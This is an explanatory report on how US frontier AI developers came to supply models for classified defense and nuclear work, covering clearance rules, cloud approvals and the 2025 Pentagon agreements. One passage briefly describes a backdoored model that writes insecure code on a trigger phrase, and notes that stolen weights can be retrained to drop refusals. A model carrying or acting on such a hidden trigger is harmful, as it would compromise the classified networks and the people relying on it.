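# Frontier AI Developers in Classified Government Work Since 2024, and What Its Security Rules Cover

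## What a company must do to handle classified information

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the main ones are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). At the start of 2024 these companies had almost no classified business. All four now supply models that run on secret defense and intelligence networks. They first did so through cloud providers and defense contractors, and later signed contracts directly with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

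A company that does classified work must follow security rules that the government developed for makers of aircraft, missiles and satellites. Officials look into its owners, investigate its managers and staff, and inspect any room or computer where it will keep classified information. Because the rules exist to protect the government's information, they usually do not cover an AI model that the company built for its ordinary customers, even though the model is its most valuable asset.

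### Model weights

An AI model of this sort is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to score each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, appends it and repeats. Developers start with random weights, and a training program adjusts them repeatedly, on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, until the model's predictions are good. The final weights contain nearly everything the model has learned.

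Everything else needed to run a model is easier to get than its weights. The program that does the arithmetic is small, engineers widely understand designs like it, and anyone with money can rent chips. Whoever copies the weights can therefore run the model without paying to train it. The copy is the same list of numbers, so it works as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Because copying leaves the original weights in place, the owner may never learn of the theft. The owner also cannot get the copy back, and whoever holds it can train it further, for example to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

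A developer's weights usually exist in more than one place. The developer trains its commercial weights and serves them to ordinary customers on unclassified infrastructure that it owns or rents. A classified copy is stored on a network approved for classified information. It may be identical to the commercial weights, or it may be a copy of a government version, a model the developer has adapted for government customers. If it is identical, protecting it does not prevent a thief from stealing the same weights from the commercial infrastructure.

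### What the government may classify

Classification is a formal act by an official, under terms set by the president. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), generally known as Executive Order 13526, contains the current terms. It defines three levels by the harm an official could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure. Information is Confidential if disclosure would damage national security, Secret if it would cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it would cause exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The official must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and must use the lower level if the doubt is about which level applies.

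Information can be classified only if it meets four conditions, of which expected harm is one. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The subject must fall under one of eight headings, such as military plans, intelligence sources and methods, or technological matters relating to national security. And the information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the US government. That last condition is not in doubt for a war plan or a spy's report, but it ordinarily leaves the AI model weights that a company makes on its own account unclassified, however much harm their theft might do.

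Information also stays classified when it is restated in a new document. An employee who restates part of a Secret report must carry the Secret marking forward. Obama's order calls this derivative classification, and it requires no special authority. The definition includes generating classified information in new form, which is broad enough to cover a summary that an AI model drafts. Classified information can therefore accumulate in the questions people put to a copy of a model used for classified work, and in its answers, even if the weights were unclassified when they arrived.

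### From sponsor to facility clearance

Agencies share classified information with companies under the National Industrial Security Program. Its rules are set out in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company becomes subject to them through a classified contract, which means any contract, license, agreement or grant that requires access to classified information. This can include other transaction agreements, which are flexible Pentagon contracts, often for prototypes, to which most standard procurement rules do not automatically apply. A developer that signs one must still follow Part 117 if the work requires access to classified information.

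"Access" here means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. A company that sells software to a cleared contractor and never sees what the contractor does with it has no access under this definition, so the sale alone does not require the company to hold a clearance. A model can therefore be used on a secret network before its developer is cleared.

A company that does need access to classified information cannot apply for a clearance on its own behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires sponsorship by a government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The sponsor can act before the company has won a contract if bidders need to see classified material. An AI developer with no prospect of classified work cannot get a clearance, however good its security,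 and the government can terminate a clearance that a company no longer needs. A company may not use its clearance in advertising, but it may advertise jobs that require one, so outsiders often have to rely on job postings to learn which developers hold clearances.

For Pentagon work, the sponsor sends its request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that runs the program day to day for the military and for other departments that have signed agreements with it. DCSA examines the company mostly as a legal and financial entity. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of integrity and lawful conduct, and have enough cleared employees to carry out the rule. None of the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations specifically addresses how well the company guards its own trade secrets,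 but DCSA could ask about this under a catch-all condition that the company must not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

Foreign money gets a close look. The company fills in a questionnaire about foreign interests, and DCSA judges whether a foreign owner, lender or customer could influence it in a way that leads to unauthorized access or hurts the classified work. The remedies in the Code of Federal Regulations grow with the foreign stake:

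- For a shareholder too small to be entitled to a seat on the board, a board resolution may be enough. It names the shareholder and certifies that the company can keep it away from classified information.
- A foreign investor that has a right to a board seat but no effective control calls for a security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director.
- Where a foreign interest effectively owns or controls the company, a special security agreement can let it keep a minority voice on the board.
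- Alternatively, cleared US citizens can take over the foreign owner's votes altogether, through a voting trust or a proxy agreement.

A company under a special security agreement generally needs a further finding, called a national interest determination, before it can see Top Secret or certain other closely held information. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees the program, the government now makes that finding alongside the clearance decision, and the company has to wait longer only where another agency controls the information and must concur. These remedies are meant primarily to protect classified information, and they affect an investor's view into the company's unclassified research only incidentally.

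DCSA also clears the people in charge. Every company in the program must have a senior management official, who holds ultimate authority over its operations; a facility security officer, who supervises its security measures; and an insider threat official, who runs a program to spot employees who might leak or do damage. One person may fill more than one of these posts. Each official needs a personal clearance at the level the company is seeking. DCSA can require other directors, officers and major owners to get clearances, or let the company formally exclude them from classified information.

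Theft by a disloyal employee is one of the likelier ways for a company to lose control of its model weights, and the insider threat program may partly protect against it. A company that monitors its cleared staff for signs of espionage may well catch someone who was after the weights. But the Code of Federal Regulations defines an insider threat to include harm to a contractor's information only to the extent that it affects the duty to protect classified information, so any protection beyond that is the company's choice.

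If DCSA is satisfied, it grants a facility clearance, in some cases an interim one while investigations continue. Despite its name, the clearance applies to a legal entity, not to a building, and allows that entity to have access to classified information up to a stated level. If DCSA later "invalidates" (suspends) the clearance, the company cannot win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the customer agrees.

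### Clearing people and approving storage

A facility clearance does not by itself give anyone access to classified information. Each employee who will see such information needs a personnel clearance, which is the government's finding that the person may have access to it. The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. Employers may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Only US citizens can get clearances, with a rare exception for foreigners whose skills a contract urgently needs. That exception never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so some of the people who know a model best may be unable to work on its classified copy.

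To store classified information, a company also needs a safeguarding approval, which DCSA gives separately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a favorable finding about a company "does not convey authority to store classified information." The Code's *Safeguarding classified information* requires contractors to keep classified material in government-approved containers, vaults or specially built open storage areas. They must check at the end of the working day that everything is locked up, and maintain a system to detect anyone carrying material in or out without authority. Alarm systems must be approved before installation, and guards must respond to alarms within set times. For Top Secret material, the contractor normally appoints control officials, takes an inventory every year and has two authorized people carry out any destruction.

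Controls like these would make commercial model weights much harder to steal, but the rule requires them only for classified material. A company that stores no classified material does not need the approval, and much classified work takes place at another organization's site.

### A cleared subsidiary with an excluded parent

Because a facility clearance belongs to a legal entity, a company can also decide which of its entities will hold it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, DCSA processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately. If DCSA decides that the parent also needs a clearance, it must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. To exclude the parent instead, the governing board adopts a resolution, using wording supplied in the Code, declaring that the parent will not require or have the subsidiary's classified information and "can be effectively and formally excluded from"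 it. The resolution must also declare that the parent is not in a position to harm the subsidiary's performance of its classified contracts. DCSA receives a copy and may reject the arrangement.

Corporate groups have reason to do this because it confines investigations, paperwork and inspections to a small unit that deals with the government, while the rest of the business carries on as before. If an AI developer took this route, the excluded parent could be the entity that owned and trained the commercial weights. The parent would have committed to staying away from classified information, so the safeguards for that information would not apply to anything it held.

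A prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, needs a facility clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if they do all the classified work. An uncleared developer therefore cannot take a classified contract and pass the classified work to a cleared subcontractor, but it can sell its model to a cleared company that holds the contract.

### The contract security specification

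The contract security specification, DD Form 254, states the clearance, access and safeguarding that a particular classified contract requires. The contracting office attaches one to the contract, and a prime contractor issues a separate one to each subcontractor. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018) explain each of the form's eighteen boxes. The department has also released a completed form, *Contract Security Classification Specification*, which is useful here as an ordinary example. It covers a support contract in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. The contract is unrelated to AI and provides administrative, policy and analytic help to a unit called the Influence and Perception Management Office.

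In Box 1a, the contracting office enters the facility clearance level the contractor must hold. In Box 1b, it enters the level of classified material the contractor must store at its own site, which cannot be higher than the level in 1a. The released form has "Top Secret" in 1a and "None" in 1b.

Boxes 2 to 7 give contract numbers, the version of the form and the names of the contractor and any subcontractors. Box 8 lists the only places where people may work with classified information. In the released form, these are government facilities in and around Washington. Box 9 gives a short unclassified description of the purchase.

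In box 10, the contracting office ticks the special kinds of information the contractor will need, such as intelligence, nuclear weapons data and NATO documents, wherever the contractor will see them. Box 11 covers how the contractor will do the work, and two of its lines matter most for an AI company. Line 11a is for a contractor that will see classified information only at a government site or another contractor's site. Line 11c is for a contractor that will receive, store and generate classified material at its own facility, and it gives the contractor grounds to seek approval for classified computer systems there. The Department of Defense forbids ticking both lines. A contractor under 11a must have "None" or "N/A" in box 1b, and whoever runs the work site safeguards the information.

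Under box 12, the contractor may not publish anything about the contract, classified or not, without government approval, except for a few kinds of information that the program's rules exempt. Box 13 contains free-text security guidance and takes up most of the released form. Staff on this contract handle information up to Top Secret, including intelligence that requires special access controls. They use the Pentagon's Secret network, SIPRNet, and its Top Secret counterpart, JWICS, at places the customer chooses. They may not bring phones into the rooms where they do this work, take classified work home, or install software on the network without approval from its government authorizing official. Box 14 adds requirements beyond the standard rules, box 15 lists who inspects, and the last three boxes contain contacts, signatures and a distribution list.

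A company can hold a Top Secret clearance while none of its own buildings or computers is approved to store classified information. The form covers only one contract, and the same contractor might have a vault for another, but the combination is routine enough that the instructions include a line for it. An AI developer in that position could send cleared engineers to a government building to work on a classified copy of its model, while its own offices remained unapproved for classified storage and the commercial weights stayed on its ordinary servers.

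### Approvals for clouds and networks

Because AI models run in data centers, much of the approval that matters to their developers concerns computers. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), and the grades are IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6. IL2 is for public and other low-risk data. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but that contractors must protect by set rules. IL5 covers more sensitive unclassified data. It is not approved for any classified data, though newcomers often take it to mean "nearly top secret." Only IL6 is for classified data, up to Secret, and the scale does not cover Top Secret systems. Each grade applies to a particular cloud service and to nothing else its seller owns. When a developer announces that a model is available at IL6, it means officials have approved an environment in which a copy of the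 model runs. That approval does not cover the developer's offices or the machines on which it trains models.

Every such approval has an authorization boundary, which encloses the systems that officials have examined and approved. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out a seven-step procedure for contractors' own classified systems. The contractor prepares, categorizes the system by the harm a breach would cause, selects security controls, puts them in place and assesses whether they work. A government official then decides whether to authorize the system, which may not process classified information until it is authorized. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and a change that affects security may require a new authorization. Unless the contract requires more, the starting standard is moderate for confidentiality but low for integrity, meaning protection against unauthorized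 alteration. That default seems reasonable for stored documents but less so for model weights, because someone who alters them can change how the model behaves.

Many classified systems are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or other outside networks. People bring in software and data through controlled transfers, either by carrying physical media or by using equipment that checks what passes. An attacker on the internet cannot simply log in and download the classified copy of the model, and the developer cannot use the internet to update that copy or monitor its use. The air gap protects only the classified network, and the commercial weights must stay reachable by systems that answer millions of customers online.

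None of these approvals covers the whole government. Five agencies have their own authority under the program: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they are not supposed to repeat each other's examination of a company, so a facility clearance usually carries over from one agency to another. But access to some kinds of secrets is controlled separately. The Director of National Intelligence decides who gets access to intelligence sources and methods, and the Secretary of Energy does the same for nuclear weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy also grants individuals its own clearances, called Q and L, and inspects contractors itself. Responsibility can be divided even within a single contract. On the one covered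 by the released form, DCSA inspects the ordinary classified material, but the Defense Intelligence Agency has exclusive responsibility for the specially controlled intelligence. A developer whose model is approved for a Secret Pentagon cloud still needs approval from different officials before the CIA or a nuclear weapons laboratory can run it on their own networks.

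## 2024: models reach classified networks through cloud providers and defense contractors

Microsoft, Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir had spent years building computer systems that the US government would approve for classified data. In 2024 they began installing frontier models on these systems. The models' developers therefore did not need classified facilities of their own, but they had to relax their rules about how customers could use their models.

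### OpenAI and Anthropic change their policies

In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons, and gave cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as an example of national security work that fit its mission. Microsoft, which had a license to OpenAI's models and sold them under its own terms, had been preparing a version for spy agencies since 2022.

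Anthropic made an exception to its usage policy for selected government customers. Its account of its early government work comes from its March 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon and other agencies. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a government addendum to the policy lets agencies use Claude to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which civilian customers may not do. A comment in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, quotes Anthropic as saying that the exception applied to "carefully selected government entities" and left in place the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation, malicious hacking, and designing or using weapons.

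In the New York Times interview *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, the guest says Anthropic and the Pentagon reached an agreement on classified use in the summer of 2024. Anthropic's first direct agreement with the Pentagon's central AI office came a year later, so the 2024 agreement probably set terms for using Claude through other companies.

Contact with intelligence agencies may have started earlier. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the independent journalist Jack Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. He also reports that Anthropic hired a former Palantir employee to pitch its models to US intelligence agencies, including for military targeting. His reporting does not establish that Claude was running on a classified network at the time. Anthropic says it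 began building "infrastructure, partnerships, regulatory approvals" for government work in 2023, which is consistent with Poulson's dates, but it names neither agency in that account.

Poulson also found a $3.5 million contract, active in March 2026, under which OpenAI provided "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Staff can learn to use a product without its weights being on a classified network, so the contract is weak evidence that OpenAI's weights were on one. Outsiders have trouble checking this because, as Poulson points out, other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site.

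### Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4

The CIA launched a ChatGPT-like service for unclassified work in 2023, but intelligence officials also wanted a model that could process classified information. Microsoft announced one on May 7, 2024. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported the details, citing William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions.

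Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud that had no internet connection and that only the US government could access. CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024) identifies the host as Azure Government Top Secret, Microsoft's cloud for top secret data. It also names the Pentagon as the user, but Manson, whose account is closer to the source, reports that Microsoft built the service for the intelligence agencies.

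The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Copying the model's weights would have been quick, but a commercial chatbot also relies on other services to check passwords, filter content, store files and spread requests across many chips. It normally reaches these services over a network, so an air-gapped cloud needs a local replacement for each one.

Chappell called the model "static," meaning that it could read files but not learn from them. He said the aim was to stop it from absorbing secrets in users' questions and later revealing them. Language models do not ordinarily change their weights as they answer. They hold the question and any attached documents in temporary memory, and a conversation affects the weights only if someone later uses it for training. Microsoft ruled out such training, so secrets would not enter the weights, though they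 could still build up in stored files and conversation records on the Top Secret cloud.

The service went live on May 2, and about 10,000 people could in theory access it. But the intelligence agencies had not yet tested or accredited it, so Chappell's statement that it was "answering questions" does not mean that analysts were already giving it Top Secret reports. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately respond to Manson's requests for comment, so this account of the launch relies on statements from a Microsoft executive.

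OpenAI needed no classified facility for any of this. Microsoft already had the cloud, the cleared staff and the government customers.

### A Top Secret test with the Department of Energy

Claude was also evaluated in a Top Secret environment in 2024. In the complaint, Anthropic describes the evaluation as a collaboration with the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Specialists from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

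Such a test is hard to run on a commercial server. Evaluators have to ask about the steps that stop amateurs and judge whether the model's answers would work. Both the questions and the correct answers may be classified, so a cleared weapons scientist cannot type them into an ordinary chatbot. The evaluators can work freely only if they have a copy of the model on a classified network.

An evaluation is a smaller step than a deployment because it can end after a few weeks and no agency has to rely on the model for its daily work. The developer won't learn much from it, however, unless some of its staff can see the classified results. According to Anthropic, the government has consistently granted the company's staff the clearances they need for classified work. Those clearances apply to individuals, so they are not evidence that the government has approved Anthropic's offices for classified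 storage.

### Claude in Palantir's Secret cloud

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models through Palantir. Access had begun earlier that month. The companies proposed using Claude for fairly ordinary office work, such as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents.

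Users accessed Claude through Palantir's AI Platform, which connects language models to an organization's data. Claude ran on Amazon SageMaker, a service for running AI models. Both products operated in an environment that Palantir, with support from AWS, had gotten accredited at IL6, the Pentagon's grade for data up to Secret. The accreditation came from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology. Palantir and AWS were among a small number of companies with IL6 accreditation.

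That small number explains much about who got the business. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a head start in selling it AI. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic. Another contractor, Scale AI, was offering defense customers a version of Meta's Llama called Defense Llama. Meta had published Llama's weights for anyone to download, so a contractor could install them without exposing a trade secret. Anthropic kept Claude's weights private, so it had to trust its partners with a copy.

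The Palantir arrangement was still in place in July 2025, when Anthropic announced a direct Pentagon contract and described Claude as already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. Anthropic also said its earliest federal deployments had begun more than a year before, which is earlier than the Palantir announcement. Some of those may have been on unclassified systems.

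### Working under a partner's approval

Microsoft and Palantir used much the same method. The partner builds an environment and gets government approval to use it for classified data. It then moves the model's weights and the software that runs them into the environment, and connects them to a program its customers already use. When an analyst asks a question, the partner's software sends it to the classified copy of the model, and the reply comes back without leaving the environment. To update the model, someone has to bring in a new set of weights.

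For the developer, this resembles selling an engine to an aircraft maker. A developer that hands over the model and never sees the questions or answers needs no clearance. If the partner needs help with a fault, the partner can describe the problem in unclassified terms, or the developer can send a cleared engineer.

For Claude, the IL6 approval covered Palantir's environment and the AWS infrastructure under it. Officials look at how such an environment stores data, separates users, records activity and handles software changes. They also look at its operators, because administrators can often read or copy data that ordinary users cannot, and at its connections to other networks, where data could leave or an attacker could get in.

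Anthropic's offices, the computing clusters where it trained Claude, and the servers from which it sold Claude to everyone else were outside that boundary. An official deciding whether Palantir's cloud could hold Secret data did not need to know how many Anthropic employees could download the weights, or whether a foreign intelligence service had gotten into the training cluster. Anthropic did obtain authorization under FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, but that is a separate approval for unclassified use.

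This division makes sense for the government's secrets, because none of them were at Anthropic. It works less well for the model, because the November 2024 announcement covered the same Claude 3 and 3.5 families that Anthropic was selling to the public. A thief could have tried to steal them from outside Palantir's environment, and would have had no reason to start inside it, since it may well have been the hardest place in the world to steal them from.

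A compromised model could also endanger the classified network itself. Someone who tampered with a model during training could give it a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code when a certain phrase appears, and the partner would copy that behavior into the approved environment with the model. Officials can scan ordinary software for known malicious code, but nobody has a reliable way to search billions of weights for a hidden instruction. The approved environment could limit the damage, for instance by preventing the model from sending data out, but its approval did not require inspecting the place where the model was made.

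### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The Department of Energy's National Laboratories did not need a contractor's cloud, because they had supercomputers. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons for the NNSA. They began with unclassified tools. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) reports that its employees got a chatbot, SandiaAI Chat, in May 2024 and could ask it sensitive unclassified questions.

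A larger project followed on January 30, 2025, when OpenAI agreed to put one of its o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. These models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it, and Los Alamos announced at the outset that Venado would move to a classified network. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the model together. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review proposed uses and advise on safety.

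In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of a model called o3 to the Los Alamos laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The files had to be delivered by hand because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

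The guards are harder to explain by the classification rules. OpenAI had made o3 for its ordinary customers and released it the month before, and by Keating's chronology, Venado was still doing general scientific research when the briefcases arrived. Most likely, OpenAI, the laboratory or both thought the weights were worth protecting for their own sake. If so, this is a rare public example of how a developer protects its weights in transit. The armed escort did not protect the copies of o3 that were already running in commercial data centers for paying customers.

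Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August 2025, but a May 15 news item from Los Alamos National Laboratory described the machine "as it moves to a classified network." On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 after moving "earlier this year." The move had probably begun by mid-May and was complete by August 28. Vox's date may reflect the end of the move or just the announcement.

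The order of events also matters for the weights. If they arrived in May and the network changed afterward, that change turned an ordinary copy of o3 into a classified one, possibly without altering any of the numbers in the file.

Since the move, researchers have been able to use the model with nuclear weapons data. The laboratory says its purposes include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so weapons scientists rely on simulations and on records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming. The move also cut off several unclassified research projects on the machine. Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less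 sensitive science.

OpenAI's model ran on Venado, which the government owns, rather than in a private partner's cloud. A contractor was still involved, because Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the NNSA. Venado is the Department of Energy's responsibility, so an IL6 approval from the Pentagon would not have authorized it. In both cases, the approval applied to the system hosting the model. Sending a copy of o3 to New Mexico did not bring OpenAI's training clusters under the laboratory's security rules.

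In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff, but it did not present this as a classified installation. The Trump administration also wants AI developers to benefit from what the national laboratories produce. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a plan in which new scientific data feed back into AI development. Because a static model on an air-gapped machine sends nothing back to its developer, the plan needs a way to move data out of the laboratory, and someone will have to decide which data may leave.

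### The claims to be first

Almost every organization covered here has claimed to be the first at something. These claims are easy to confuse, partly because later accounts tend to omit their qualifiers.

| Claim | On whose word |
|---|---|
| First major language model to operate fully separated from the internet (May 2024) | Microsoft's William Chappell, in Manson |
| First facility in the nuclear security enterprise to give employees such a chatbot (May 2024) | Sandia National Laboratories |
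| First frontier AI lab to evaluate a model with the Department of Energy in a Top Secret environment (2024) | Anthropic |
| First industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments (November 2024) | Palantir, in its announcement with Anthropic |
| First use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer like Venado (August 2025) | Laboratory director Thom Mason, in Los Alamos National Laboratory |

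Chappell's claim depends on the word "major," because people were already running Llama on disconnected laptops in 2023. Palantir claims only to be the first company to bring in Claude, so another model could have been in use earlier. Mason's claim is the most careful of the five, and would still be true if other companies' reasoning models had run earlier on other kinds of computer.

Microsoft announced that GPT-4 was live on a Top Secret cloud six months before the Palantir arrangement of late 2024. Yet Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* called Claude, "by public accounts," the first large language model operating inside classified systems, and dated this to the Palantir arrangement. The claim could still be right if "operating" means doing accredited work, since Microsoft's service was awaiting accreditation when it was announced. The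 order can't be settled without knowing when the intelligence agencies accredited Microsoft's service.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. That wording excludes Microsoft, which had installed an OpenAI model rather than its own. But Palantir and Amazon supplied the classified environment for Claude, so Anthropic's claim also relies on counting a partner's deployment as its own. If Microsoft's deployment counts as OpenAI's in the same way, OpenAI has a reasonable case for having been first.

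## 2025: direct Pentagon contracts and government versions of the models

Until mid-2025, the Pentagon got frontier models mainly through cloud providers and defense contractors. That summer it signed agreements directly with the developers, with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces. The developers agreed to build prototypes and give advice. OpenAI, Google and xAI made further agreements in 2026 to put their models on classified military networks.

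### Four awards of up to $200 million

The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an agreement with OpenAI Public Sector LLC to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "both warfighting and enterprise domains," where "enterprise" means the Pentagon's office and business functions. A day later, an official from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said that more such partnerships were coming, according to DefenseScoop.

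The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three more awards with nearly identical wording, to Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC. It does not connect AIQ Phase to any AI developer, but the CDAO (2025) announced the same day that its partners were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so AIQ Phase must have signed for xAI.

Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, the most the Pentagon can spend under it unless the parties raise the limit. A company can count only on money that the government has obligated, or legally committed. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each developer, about 1 percent of the ceiling. It would spend the full $800 million only if the CDAO exercised all its options, which it did not have to do, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. OpenAI's revenue was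 then running at $10 billion a year, enough to bring in the obligated sum in under two hours.

The commitment had hardly grown by the end of March 2026, when HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal procurement, showed $2.0 million obligated to OpenAI in total. The agreement's recorded potential value had risen by one dollar. The Pentagon may have paid for later work through other agreements, or the database may be out of date. US Cyber Command committed more money to its smaller agreement with OpenAI for training staff, obligating the whole $3.5 million in October 2025, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

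Sources also differ on how long the agreements last. The Pentagon's lists give an estimated completion date of July 2026 for all four, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015* give end dates in July 2027 for the Anthropic and AIQ Phase agreements. OpenAI's agreement originally ended in June 2026, and an amendment added a year. The July 2026 date may have marked the end of a first phase.

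At these prices, the Pentagon bought little influence over how the developers ran their businesses. Two million dollars might pay a few engineers to build a prototype, but it would cover little of the cost of rebuilding security at a company that serves millions of customers.

The Pentagon also kept using partners alongside the direct agreements. In the same announcement, the CDAO said it was giving military commands and the Joint Staff access to models through an Army workspace that runs on software from Ask Sage, and using models inside existing data platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that OpenAI's award came months after Microsoft's OpenAI-based services had won approval at the highest classification level. Microsoft's GPT-4 service went live in May 2024 while still awaiting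 accreditation. If the approval came in early 2025, as "months" suggests, Claude was probably doing accredited classified work first, through Palantir.

The CDAO wanted the developers' staff as well as their models. It said it would draw on their "technology and talent" to develop agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps on its own rather than just answering a question. A reseller can supply the model, but it has fewer people who know how the developer built it or what the next model will be able to do.

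### How an other transaction agreement differs from a contract

All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. The name comes from laws that let certain agencies enter into transactions "other than" ordinary contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Congress wanted these agreements to attract companies that avoid government work because of the paperwork.

Much of the text in an ordinary contract comes from standard clauses. The Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defense supplement prescribe which clauses go into which contracts, and a company usually has little room to remove one. Contracts that require access to classified information include a clause that binds the company to the industrial security rules. Another clause requires defense contractors that hold controlled unclassified information to meet a federal security standard on the computers that hold it, and to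 report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

The acquisition regulations do not apply by default to an other transaction agreement, so either clause binds the developer only if the two sides include it. They can also soften the standard wording. An outsider therefore cannot infer the cybersecurity terms from the type of agreement and has to read them.

However, the developers cannot negotiate exemptions from the rules for classified information. If the work requires access to it, they still need a facility clearance and a security specification, normally a DD Form 254. The freedom to negotiate matters more for the unclassified side of the business, where the developer keeps its commercial weights.

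HigherGov's entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase list an exemption from the government's cost accounting standards and "significant participation" by a nontraditional contractor. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has not recently done defense work under the full set of those standards. Its participation is one of the conditions that allow the Pentagon to use a prototype agreement. HigherGov also lists the three awards as competed. That status could be worth more to the developers than the first $2 million, because if a company successfully completes its prototype after a competitive award, the Pentagon can give it a follow-on production deal without another competition.

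### What the released agreements contain

The public knew little about the terms until September 2026, when the news site The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. It had obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Its article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, covers the 2025 agreements with all four developers and some later amendments.

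The developers agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting." OpenAI had described its award more mildly in its 2025 announcement, mentioning health care for service members, easier access to program and purchasing data, and cyber defense.

All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the developer to share information with each other. The Pentagon could give a developer benchmark datasets, which are questions or tasks for measuring how well a model does military work. It could also brief the company on operations and threats, and share its plans for adopting AI. In return, the developers would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models performed and what future ones might do. Google would also tell the Pentagon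 about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries," in both classified and unclassified settings.

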